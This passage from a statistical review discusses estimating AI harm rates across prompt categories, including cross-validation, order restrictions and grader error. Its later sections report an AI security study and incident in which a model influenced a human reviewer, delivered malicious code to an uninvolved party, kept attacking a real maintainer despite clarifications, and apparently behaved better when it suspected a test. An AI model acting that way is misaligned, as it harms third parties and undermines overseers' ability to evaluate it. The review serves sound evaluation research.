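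A small model, gpt-5-nano, predicted every rating from the text of the conversation, for about six dollars in total. Its predictions correlated only 0.40 with individual ratings but 0.93 with the category averages. The researchers also used facts about each response, such as its length and whether the user chose it over the alternatives.

On the 100-point satisfaction scale, the root mean squared error was 2.5 points for the direct estimates and 1.5 for the best smoothed estimates. In one sample that the researchers examined closely, smoothing helped most where data were scarce. In the quarter of categories with the least precise direct estimates, the 95% intervals averaged 15 points wide before smoothing, 12 with tuned PPI alone, and 7 after smoothing. Those categories also had the lowest satisfaction, so the estimates improved most where problems were most likely.

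A safety evaluator may not have extra information this good. Users rated the responses they chose at 82 on average and the others at 54, so knowing which response a user chose helps a lot to predict its rating. With the judge's predictions but not the facts about each response, the best error was 1.9 points. Satisfaction also differs from harm because almost every rating adds some information about the average, while most harmless responses look alike.

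### Choosing an estimator by cross-validation

Outside such tests, an evaluator doesn't know the true rates and needs another way to compare estimators. Dong and Li (2026), in *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators*, developed a method for household surveys and used it to compare estimates of female literacy in Zambia. It has three steps:

1. Divide the graded responses in each category at random into $K$ groups, called folds.
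2. For each fold, calculate the candidate estimate from the other folds and a direct estimate from the fold itself.
3. Average the squared differences between the two.

This simple score is biased in two ways. First, the held-out direct estimates have errors of their own, which make every candidate look worse. Dong and Li remove most of this bias by measuring how much the held-out estimates vary between folds and how that variation relates to variation in the candidate's estimates.

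The second bias arises because all the folds come from one sample. If the sample contains too many harmful responses, the folds on average do too, and a candidate that reproduces the sample's error looks accurate. Dong and Li calculate a limit on this bias and do not rank two candidates whose scores are too close. On the PRISM data, the scores were too close in every comparison.

Kawano and colleagues estimate the second bias and remove it. If $S_d^{adj}$ is Dong and Li's adjusted score for a category and $\hat\theta_d^{\,M}$ is the candidate estimate, the debiased score is

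$$S_d^{deb}=S_d^{adj}-V_d+2\operatorname{Cov}\big(\hat\theta_d,\hat\theta_d^{\,M}\big).$$

The covariance measures how much the candidate shares the direct estimate's error. It equals $V_d$ when the candidate is the direct estimate itself, so the correction adds $V_d$ to the score. It is zero when the candidate is a guess that uses no grades, so the correction subtracts $V_d$.

The researchers compared four ways of choosing among seven estimators, using the same number of ratings each time. The last column shows the error each method reported for its chosen estimator, divided by that estimator's true error.

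| Method | True error of the chosen estimator | Reported error ÷ true error |
|---|---|---|
| Debiased cross-validation | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| Simple cross-validation | 1.53 | 4.00 |
| Two samples, split 50/50 | 1.56 | 2.59 |
| Two samples, split 80/20 | 1.68 | 3.54 |

The first three led to about equally good choices, but only the debiased score gave a realistic error. That error matters for deciding whether the estimates are good enough to publish or the sample was too small.

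### The same correction in the cone information criterion

The cone information criterion, which compares direct and order-restricted estimates, uses the same covariance. Let $\tilde\theta_d$ be the order-restricted estimate. Because the direct estimate is right on average, expanding the square gives

$$E\big[(\hat\theta_d-\tilde\theta_d)^2\big]=\operatorname{MSE}(\tilde\theta_d)+V_d-2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\theta_d,\tilde\theta_d),$$

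and therefore

$$\operatorname{MSE}(\tilde\theta_d)=E\big[(\hat\theta_d-\tilde\theta_d)^2\big]-V_d+2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\theta_d,\tilde\theta_d).$$

The cone information criterion adds twice the covariance to the squared difference. It leaves out $-V_d$, which is the same for every candidate and so doesn't affect which one is selected. The debiased score makes the full correction but starts from a cross-validation score instead of the squared difference.

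An evaluator could therefore compare an order-restricted estimate with PPI and Fay–Herriot estimates on one scale. Oliva and colleagues calculate the covariance from the observed pools. With independent errors, it equals $V_d$ times the category's share of its pool's weight. In the earlier example of five vulnerability tiers, tier 3 supplied 40 of the 140 responses in its pool, so its covariance is 2/7 of its variance.

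The pools change from sample to sample, but this formula is still right on average if the errors are normal and the variances are known. For example, for two equally weighted categories with the same true rate, it averages $0.75V_d$, which is the exact covariance.

Cross-validation may work less well for order-restricted estimates than for smooth ones. The debiased score assumes that fits with one fold left out are centred very close to the full-sample fit. When two categories are nearly tied, leaving out a few responses can change whether the estimator pools them. Small categories are also a problem, because with 25 graded responses in five folds, one harmful response changes a held-out rate by 20 percentage points. None of the seven candidates that Kawano and colleagues compared was order-restricted, so the score's accuracy for such estimates is unknown.

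### Rare violations at Pinterest

Dobi and colleagues describe a system at Pinterest that measures outcomes much rarer than wrong answers or dissatisfied users. It estimates the share of views that go to content violating a given policy, and had run daily for more than a year when they described it. Each daily sample provides estimates for many segments, such as countries, parts of the app and content of different ages.

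Across three policy areas, selecting items by a risk score as well as by number of views made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. Relying too heavily on the score widens the intervals, because a few low-scoring items then get very large weights. In a simulation, multiplying views by the score narrowed the intervals by 46%, but using the fourth power of the score made them 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself.

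A language model labels the sampled items, which makes very large samples affordable. The three policy areas use 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 labels a day, enough to detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% in the violation rate.

Even so, a segment can be too small for a precise estimate. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, estimating that rate to within 20% of its value takes an effective sample of about 96,000. Splitting that sample equally among 20 segments would give each one a margin of error of about 90% of the rate. Dobi and colleagues suggest larger samples and combining results over a week, which improve precision without assuming that segments are alike or ranked.

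More labels can't fix a labeller's mistakes, however. If 0.1% of content violates a policy and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false. When the model catches a share $r$ of violations and wrongly flags a share $q$ of other content, its measured rate $\theta^L$ can be corrected with

$$\theta=\frac{\theta^{L}-q}{r-q}.$$

If these errors differ between segments, they could even reverse the order of the measured rates. Suppose two segments have true rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, and the labeller catches 90% of violations in both. If it wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless content in the first and 0.05% in the second, the measured rates are about 0.29% and 0.23%. An order restriction based on the true order would pool them at a value above both true rates. Finding the cause requires human grades from each segment, and Pinterest sends a random part of its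 daily sample to people for this purpose.

### Softer uses of an order

An evaluator who only partly trusts an order can let it inform the estimates without forcing them to follow it. Oliva and colleagues acknowledge that strict order restrictions may be too demanding for some populations and suggest relaxing them.

The simplest way is to make the severity tier one of the category descriptions $x_d$ in a Fay–Herriot model. The data then determine whether predicted harm rates rise or fall with severity, and by how much. If harm is unrelated to severity, the estimated slope will be close to zero and the evaluator loses little. But a single slope assumes equal steps between tiers, and six tiers provide little data for estimating a slope, a starting level and the variation around them. In the benchmark study, good category descriptions improved accuracy more than shrinkage alone, so the tier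 would be worth including if it predicts harm at all.

Another way is to penalise reversals. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, write many methods of partial pooling in one form, which chooses rates $t_1,\dots,t_D$ to minimise

$$\sum_{d=1}^{D}L_d(t_d)+\kappa\,P(t_1,\dots,t_D).$$

$L_d$ measures how badly a rate fits its category's data, $P$ penalises patterns the evaluator thinks are unlikely, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. Fay–Herriot shrinkage penalises the squared distance from the shared prediction, with a strength of $1/\sigma^2$ when $L_d$ is the squared misfit divided by $V_d$. Nearly-isotonic regression penalises only reversals of the assumed order. Bi and colleagues warn that choosing $\kappa$ to minimise average error can hide large errors in a small group.

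Small-area models can also include the order, as in work by Rueda and Lombardía (2012) and by Nandram and co-authors. A Bayesian model of this kind gives zero probability to any set of rates that breaks the order and averages over the rest. It can combine this strict restriction with shrinkage, and its estimates differ from those that pooling gives.

Suppose two categories have direct estimates of 12% and 8%, each with a standard error of 6 points, and the evaluator assumes that the first category has the lower rate. Pooling gives 10% for both. A Bayesian model with a uniform prior over pairs of rates in that order gives about 7.2% for the first and 12.8% for the second. This reverses the order of the direct estimates because the model averages only over gaps where the second rate is higher.

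This can create differences that aren't in the data. If both direct estimates were 10%, the same model would give 6.6% and 13.4%. Adding the Fay–Herriot assumption that true rates typically lie within about 3 points of a shared 10% makes the estimates less extreme. For direct estimates of 12% and 8%, the model then gives 8.6% and 11.4%. An evaluator using such a model should report how much the results change with the prior assumptions, especially for a category assumed to be safe.

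### AI studies that come close to imposing an order

Searches of preprints found no AI evaluation that imposes an order on its categories' rates. Several studies use the same algorithm, isotonic regression, for another purpose. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) uses it to convert AI judges' scores to an expert panel's scale, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) converts judge scores in a similar way. Both assume, as Emmenegger and colleagues do, that the trusted ratings rise with the judge's scores.

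*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) comes closest. It uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm to make a model's numerical scores follow a ranking supplied by people. The ranking comes from outside the scores, as it would in an order-restricted evaluation, but it orders individual items rather than the harm rates of categories.

Some safety studies have severity scales but don't use them to restrict estimates. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests whether AI judges of spoken conversations give lower average safety scores at higher severity levels. Imposing that order would hide the failures that the test is meant to find. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) has four severity levels and reports Wilson intervals for its rates. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) analyzes 82,256 harm ratings using random effects for prompts and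 annotators, which are a form of shrinkage.

Researchers could run an easy first test on the benchmark data that Kawano and colleagues released. They could rank the 34 task types by how often earlier models answered them correctly, impose that order on estimates from small samples of phi-4's results, and check whether the error is close to 0.059.

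## Whether harm rates follow the severity of prompts

Any method that uses an order, whether as a strict rule or a soft assumption, works well only if the order is roughly right. Some orders are true by definition, but orders among categories of prompts or users depend on how models behave. Recent tests contradict several orders that seem obvious.

### Orders that hold by definition

Every severely harmful response is also harmful, so a category's rate of severe harm can't exceed its overall rate of harm. The same is true whenever one grading rule counts everything that a stricter rule counts. In the tests by Li and colleagues, for example, the rate that included partial compliance (21%) could not have been lower than the rate for full compliance alone (17%).

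If the rates of harmful and severely harmful responses come from the same graded responses, imposing the order doesn't change the estimates. When a grader finds 5 harmful responses in 50, at most 5 can be severe, so the direct estimates are already in order.

The order can help when the rates come from separate samples. Suppose graders check 50 random responses for severe harm only and find it in 4, or 8%. In another round, they check 200 random responses from the same category for any harm and find it in 10, or 5%. Severe harm can't be more common than harm of any kind, so the estimator pools the samples and sets both rates to 14 in 250, or 5.6%. The order also tightens upper bounds. If 30 responses contain no severe harm, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 9.5%, but another 300 responses with no harm of any kind lower the bound to 0.9%.

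The graders must apply the same standard in both rounds. Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024), in *HarmLevelBench*, had people and a model grade responses to 56 prompts. In one adversarial test, people counted every response as a successful attack, but the model graded only 91% as even partly compliant. An evaluator who took the rate of successful attacks from people and the rate of partial compliance from the model could get a lower rate under the supposedly looser standard.

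Even on a scale of successive stages, a later stage can be more common than an earlier one, because a model can skip stages. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested eight models in simulated cybersecurity tasks for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and recorded how many runs reached each stage of increasingly unsanctioned behaviour. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 influenced a human reviewer in about 6% of 200 runs but reached the next stage, delivering malicious code, in 8%. If the count for each stage also included runs that reached any later stage, the rates could not rise from one stage to the next.

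Harm within ten attempts is at least as likely as harm within five, and at most twice as likely, because a harmful response among the ten must fall in the first five or the last five. An evaluator can therefore impose both limits on the estimates. Suppose 6 of 40 random prompts (15%) produce harm within five attempts, but only 4 of another 40 (10%) do so within ten. These rates break the lower limit, so the estimator pools them at 12.5%.

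Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how far apart such rates can be. They ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench through two small open models, first with five attempts per prompt and then with 150 in a separate run.

| Model | Prompts with a failure in 5 attempts | Prompts with a failure in 150 attempts | Share of all responses that failed, 5 / 150 attempts |
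|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 771 | 1,554 | 7.50% / 7.54% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 84 | 290 | 0.63% / 0.63% |

The order applies to the number of prompts that ever fail, which rose steeply, but not to the share of responses that fail, which hardly changed. It also applies to probabilities of failure, so observed results can depart from it. Of the 84 prompts that Gemma failed at least once in five attempts, 8 had no failures in the separate 150. This is unsurprising, because a prompt with a 1% chance of failure per attempt has a 22% chance of passing 150 attempts in a row.

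### Reasons for rates to rise or fall with severity

An order, by definition, compares two outcomes for the same prompts. To rank different prompts by severity, an evaluator has to predict how a model will treat them, and there are good arguments both for and against expecting more severe prompts to have higher harm rates.

One argument that harm rates rise with severity is that even full answers to mild prompts may do little or no harm. The lowest level of HarmLevelBench includes a question about how to "kill" a Python script, and a full answer to it harms nobody. If the lowest level consists of such prompts, its harm rate will be near zero. A grading rule that considers consequences can also make rates rise with severity, because a partial answer about a lethal weapon may count as harmful when a partial answer about petty theft does not.

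The argument for harm rates falling as severity rises is that developers focus their safety training on the most serious requests. They also have a reason to be lenient with borderline requests, which often come from people with legitimate purposes.

Both arguments could be right about different parts of the scale. Harm rates would then rise from harmless to borderline prompts and fall from borderline prompts to the most severe ones. This pattern is called an umbrella order, and an evaluator would have to know in advance which tier has the highest rate to impose it.

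The direction can also depend on how severe a response must be to count as harmful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares OpenAI models trained mainly to refuse with models trained to give as helpful an answer as safety allows. It grades the severity of unsafe responses separately for benign, dual-use and malicious prompts. High-severity failures fell most visibly on malicious prompts with the second kind of training, while failures on benign and dual-use prompts shifted from moderate to low or negligible severity.

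Training can therefore change the rate of serious harm and the rate of any harm by different amounts. Suppose 4% of responses to malicious prompts are harmful and 2% are seriously harmful, while for dual-use prompts the figures are 10% and 1%. Malicious prompts then have the lower rate of any harm but the higher rate of serious harm. An evaluator who registers an order has to specify which rate the order applies to.

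### Benchmarks that grade severity

HarmLevelBench, an early test of this question, has 56 prompts covering seven topics at eight levels of severity. Belkhiter and colleagues tried them on Vicuna 13B v1.5, an older open model. Compliance with plain requests fell as severity rose, but severity made almost no difference under the most sophisticated attacks.

These results are weak evidence about harm rates today. Each level has only seven prompts, so one response changes its rate by 14 percentage points. The levels also don't match their descriptions well. The top level is supposed to be illegal, immoral and catastrophic, but one of its prompts asks how to shoot a firearm at a target. Many prompts at the lower levels are harmless, so harm could rise from lower to higher levels even if compliance falls.

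*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger benchmark, measures harmful responses directly. It sent 3,801 combinations of an image and a text request to 17 models, and GPT-4o scored the severity of each request from 0 to 10. The table gives the average harm rates and, as a worked calculation, the estimates from imposing a rising or a falling order on them.

| Severity score | Prompts (approximate) | Harm rate | With a rising order imposed | With a falling order imposed |
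|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 870 | 30.6% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| 4–6 | 1,760 | 23.2% | 25.0% | 23.4% |
| 7–10 | 1,170 | 23.7% | 25.0% | 23.4% |

The mildest requests had the highest harm rate. Requiring the rate to rise with severity would pool all three tiers into one estimate and understate the rate for the mildest by more than 5 points. Requiring it to fall fits much better, although the rate rose by 0.6 points from the middle tier to the most severe. That rise could be chance, particularly as the benchmark contains several versions of each request, so its 3,801 prompts provide less information than 3,801 unrelated ones would.

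Imposing the rising order can improve the estimates when samples are small, even though the order is wrong. At these rates, the two-category calculation gives a break-even reversal of about 10 points with 25 responses per tier. The reversal between the two lower tiers is only 7.4 points, so imposing the order would still cut the mean squared error by roughly 13%. With 400 responses per tier, it would more than triple the error.

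The averages could also hide differences between models. Overall harm rates ranged from 11% for the safest of the 17 models to 56% for the least safe, and the models with high rates contribute most to the averages. The harm rates of a model that blocks nearly all mild requests might follow a different order.

The categories with the highest harm rates were not the most serious ones. Shi and colleagues found the highest rate, 36.8%, for economic harm, which few people would consider more serious than physical harm. Li and colleagues similarly found that models complied far more often with requests for specialised advice than with requests about violent crime.

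Published safety grades can mislead as evidence for the order of harm rates across categories. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons that gives each system a grade from Poor to Excellent for every hazard. Except for Excellent, the grade depends on the system's rate of unsafe responses divided by a reference system's rate for the same hazard. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns Good, and a ratio from 1.5 up to 3 earns Fair.

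Suppose the reference rate is 1% for one hazard and 4% for another, and a new system has rates of 2% and 4%. Its ratios to the reference rates are 2 and 1, so it gets Fair for the first hazard and Good for the second, although its rate for the second is twice as high. An evaluator who ranked the hazards by grade would wrongly conclude that the system has a higher harm rate for the first.

The benchmark also assigns every unsafe response to the hazard of its prompt. If a prompt about defamation leads a model to help with a nonviolent crime, the response counts under defamation. An expert who ranks hazards by how often models produce each kind of harm would therefore be ranking a slightly different quantity from the published rates.

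### Differences between models and versions

An order of categories found in one model is useful for predicting harm in other models only if they share that order. *ICAT* (2026) tests how well video-generating models predict the outcome of dangerous physical situations, using 909 cases in seven hazard categories. Its scores measure prediction, not harm, but they show how stable an order of categories can be across models. Electrical hazards had the lowest score of the seven for Google's Veo 3.1 and the third highest for OpenAI's Sora 2. The category has 236 cases, so a tiny sample doesn't explain the difference. Laser and radiation hazards have only 27 cases, and the paper warns that the data can't support a stable ranking for them.

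Chemical reactions and pressure bursts both scored higher than fire, electrical, impact and crushing hazards for Veo, Sora and a third model, Wan2.5. This gives a partial order that ranks 8 of the 21 pairs of categories. The order is only a hypothesis, because it comes from looking at these results, and Wan2.5's scores were all below 0.03, while Veo's reached 0.35. It could be tested on a fourth model.

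Harm rates can change far more than these scores do. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity tasks, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of 500 runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3% of 300 runs. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. A category with a constant harm rate of 5% would have switched places with these tasks in the ranking for both families.

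Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of Anthropic's improvement was real, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in use. In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, but the newer Anthropic models did this much more often.

A request for help building a weapon of mass destruction probably looks more like a test than a request for doubtful tax advice does. If models behave better when they suspect a test, a benchmark could show harm rates falling as severity rises, even if they don't fall in real traffic.

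### Changing one detail of a request

Prompts in different tiers usually differ in topic, length and wording, and any of these could explain a difference in harm rates. An evaluator can avoid this by writing several versions of one request that differ only in severity. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) uses this design to study refusals. It presents one task at five levels of harmful intent and keeps the wording as similar as possible.

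Matched versions also make small samples more informative. Suppose an evaluator writes a mild and a severe version of 100 requests. The model responds harmfully to 19 of the mild versions and 11 of the severe ones, including both versions of 10 requests. Treating these as two unrelated samples gives a one-sided p-value of about 6%. Matching them leaves 9 requests where only the mild version got a harmful response and 1 where only the severe version did. If severity made no difference, a split at least that uneven in the expected direction would happen about 1% of the time.

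Such tests are worth running even when the answer seems obvious, as AISI's replay of a real incident shows. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 acted against real people outside the exercise. The model had described its target, a software maintainer, as a simulated character. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs, or 21%.

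Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They returned Mythos 5 to the point just before the attack, in a simulation with no internet access, and added clarifications to its summary of its earlier work. These stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person and not part of the test. They ran the simulation 25 times with no clarifications and 25 times with each even number of clarifications from 2 to 16.

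The attack rate did not fall as the clarifications accumulated. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications (95% interval 87% to 100%). Only an added section explicitly telling it not to attack reduced the rate substantially, to 3 of 25 runs (12%, interval 4% to 30%).

An order restriction would have held in this test, because an assumption that the rate never rises allows it to stay the same. An evaluator who had tested only the version without clarifications could have correctly concluded that the rate with them was no higher, but an upper limit close to 100% is of little use. It would have been a serious mistake to assume that the clarifications made the model safer by some amount.

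The replay also casts doubt on using a model's own judgement of severity to predict its conduct. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the planned attack, most of its answers called the attack harmful and out of scope after about four clarifications. Yet its attack rate did not change as the evidence grew. Severity scores from a language model, like those in MME-Safety, may therefore describe requests accurately but predict poorly how often models comply.

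### Categories of users

Evaluators may want to rank users by signs of distress, language or age instead of ranking prompts.

The assumption that harm rates rise with severity has the most support for distress. In the Claude.ai study, rates of disempowerment potential rose with users' vulnerability, although one model rated both. It is less clear whether other harms also rise with distress. A user in crisis is easier to hurt, but open signs of crisis may also make a model most careful, so the rate could be highest among users whose distress is real but hard to see.

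Grading is also difficult. *AILuminate* describes a project in which a Stanford psychiatry group sorted prompts about suicide and self-harm by level of suicidal ideation. The group's experts also annotated unacceptable responses that an average annotator might miss. If ordinary graders miss more of these responses at some levels than at others, the measured order of harm rates will be unreliable.

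A model may have a higher harm rate in languages where it has had less safety training, usually those with little text online. But if it barely understands a language, it may give useless answers instead of harmful ones. In a pilot test of models that read images, with prompts in English and ten other languages, MLCommons found that some open models were "safe by accident" because they misunderstood the requests. A model's harm rate in a language could therefore rise before it falls as the model gets better at that language.

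Translated prompts add to the uncertainty, because a difference between languages could come from the prompts rather than the model. A multilingual team wrote the main AILuminate prompts in American English and followed US cultural norms. For Hindi, MLCommons commissioned 1,000 new prompts in each of two hazard categories from an Indian organisation, because its usual suppliers relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of the culture.

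A stricter rule for minors doesn't guarantee that they have a higher harm rate than adults. Suppose the rule for minors counts everything that the adult rule counts, plus some content that is harmful only to minors. A grader who applies both rules to the same 200 responses might find 6 harmful under the adult rule and 14 under the rule for minors, and the second number can't be lower than the first. But a model that recognises a child may respond more cautiously than it does to an adult, so the two groups may not receive the same responses.

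Evaluators usually have to guess a user's age from the conversation. Suppose the true harm rates are 2% for adults and 6% for minors, and only 30% of the users labelled as minors are minors. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to harm, the measured rate for users labelled as minors is 3.2%. Such mistakes shrink the measured difference between the two groups but don't reverse it, as long as the group labelled as minors has a larger share of minors than the group labelled as adults.

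An evaluator can test how a model reacts to a user's language, age or stated distress by sending the same requests and changing only the description of the user, as Emmenegger and colleagues did with race and party. This method can't show whether older and younger users ask for different things, which may affect their harm rates in real traffic just as much.

### Grading errors that reverse an order

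Grading errors that differ between categories can reverse their measured order, as with the two segments in the Pinterest example. The reversal can be large. Suppose two categories have true rates of 1% and 3%, and the grader catches 90% of harmful responses in both. It wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses in the first category and 1% in the second. The measured rates are

$$0.9\times 1\%+0.05\times 99\%\approx 5.9\%,\qquad 0.9\times 3\%+0.01\times 97\%\approx 3.7\%.$$

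The category with one third of the other's true harm rate now appears more dangerous. With equal weights, imposing the true order would then give both categories a rate of about 4.8%.

A smaller difference in graders' error rates between categories can also cause a reversal. If the false-positive rate is 1% in the second category, a rate of 2.8% in the first is enough. A gap of that size is plausible between severity tiers. Dobi and colleagues report that false positives in Pinterest's system are typically close to the policy line and rarely innocent content. A tier of borderline prompts will contain more such material than a tier of clearly harmless or clearly dangerous ones.

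Grading error can also create the order that an evaluator expects. If two categories both have a true harm rate of 2%, but the grader flags 1% of harmless responses in the milder category and 4% in the more severe one, the measured rates are about 2.8% and 5.7%. A grader that flags harmless responses more often when the subject is severe could produce this pattern in every model it grades, so repeating the test with the same grader would only make the wrong conclusion look better supported.

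Judges' error rates seem to vary between sets of responses. *Beyond Creed* (2026) has two language models judge the same responses and measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for responses from a Llama model, 0.72 for Gemma and 0.58 for Qwen. Part of that spread may come from how common harm was in each set, which also affects kappa. But either at least one judge made more mistakes on some models' responses than on others', or the mix of easy and hard cases differed.

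When the error rates are known, the formula that Dobi and colleagues use can recover the true harm rates. In the example, it gives (5.85 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 1%, for the first category and (3.67 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 3%, for the second. But the evaluator has to estimate the error rates for each category. If people check 200 harmless responses in each category, uncertainty about the false-positive rates alone puts the corrected estimates in the wrong order about 15% of the time.

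The human-checked responses must also come from the same population as the responses being graded. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their automated judge with human grades on 200 responses, and the judge caught 76% of the failures. The agreement figures they report imply that it wrongly flagged about 17 of 104 harmless responses, or 16%. But in the main experiment it flagged only 0.63% of all Gemma's responses, so its false-positive rate there can't have been much above 0.6%. The checked responses must have included a much larger share of difficult cases. Using 16% in the correction for Gemma would give an impossible harm rate of −26%.

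Pinterest's random checks avoid this problem. Dobi and colleagues normally publish uncorrected rates and correct them only when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. By that rule, an evaluator would need to correct the rates for both categories in the example before comparing them.

### What each kind of justification supports

An order that holds by definition can be imposed strictly on samples of any size. It is also the safest basis for lowering upper bounds in clean samples, where a false order can't be detected from the data. Both rates must describe the same population, and the graders must apply the same standard. Grading error doesn't break the order if the same grader gives each response a single severity grade, because every response graded as severe also counts as harmful.

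Controlled variation in severity supports an order of harm rates among versions of the same requests, for the model tested. An evaluator building a benchmark from matched versions could establish the order with one set of requests and impose it on a second set with fewer graded responses. This is weaker evidence for an order in traffic, where grave and mild requests come from different people and concern different subjects. Matched tests also establish only the direction of the average effect. In the example with 100 requests, one request was harmful only in its grave version.

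For ordinary prompt categories, the best available evidence for an order is that it has held across many models. If two categories have had the same order in three unrelated models, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another such model will reverse it is 63%. With 16 models the bound is 17%, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%. Successive versions from one developer provide less evidence than unrelated models because they share data and methods.

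The size of past reversals matters as well as their number. With 25 responses per category and harm rates near 10%, the break-even reversal is about 7 points. An evaluator could reasonably impose an order on such a sample if earlier models had broken it rarely and by only 2 or 3 points. The evaluator would need to check the order again for each version, with more responses, and would still have to publish the direct estimates in case pooling hid a dangerous category. Even repeated evidence is too weak to justify a strict upper bound for a rare harm, because a reversal of 2 points could be many times the claimed rate.

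Expert opinion alone does not justify a strict order among harm rates. Drug toxicity experts can rely on a mechanism that links dose to side effects, but no comparable mechanism links the severity of a request to the chance that a model complies. Expert opinion is still a good reason to include the severity tier as a predictor, or to penalise reversals lightly, because the estimates can then depart from it if the data contradict it.

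An evaluator can also test how well experts predict the order of harm rates. The evaluator should ask them to rank categories by how often a given model will respond harmfully under a given grading rule, not by how severe the prompts are. Six categories form 15 pairs, and a random ranking puts at least 13 of them in the right order about 3% of the time. If experts do that well on several models, ranking the categories before anyone grades the responses, their ranking for the next model deserves more weight.
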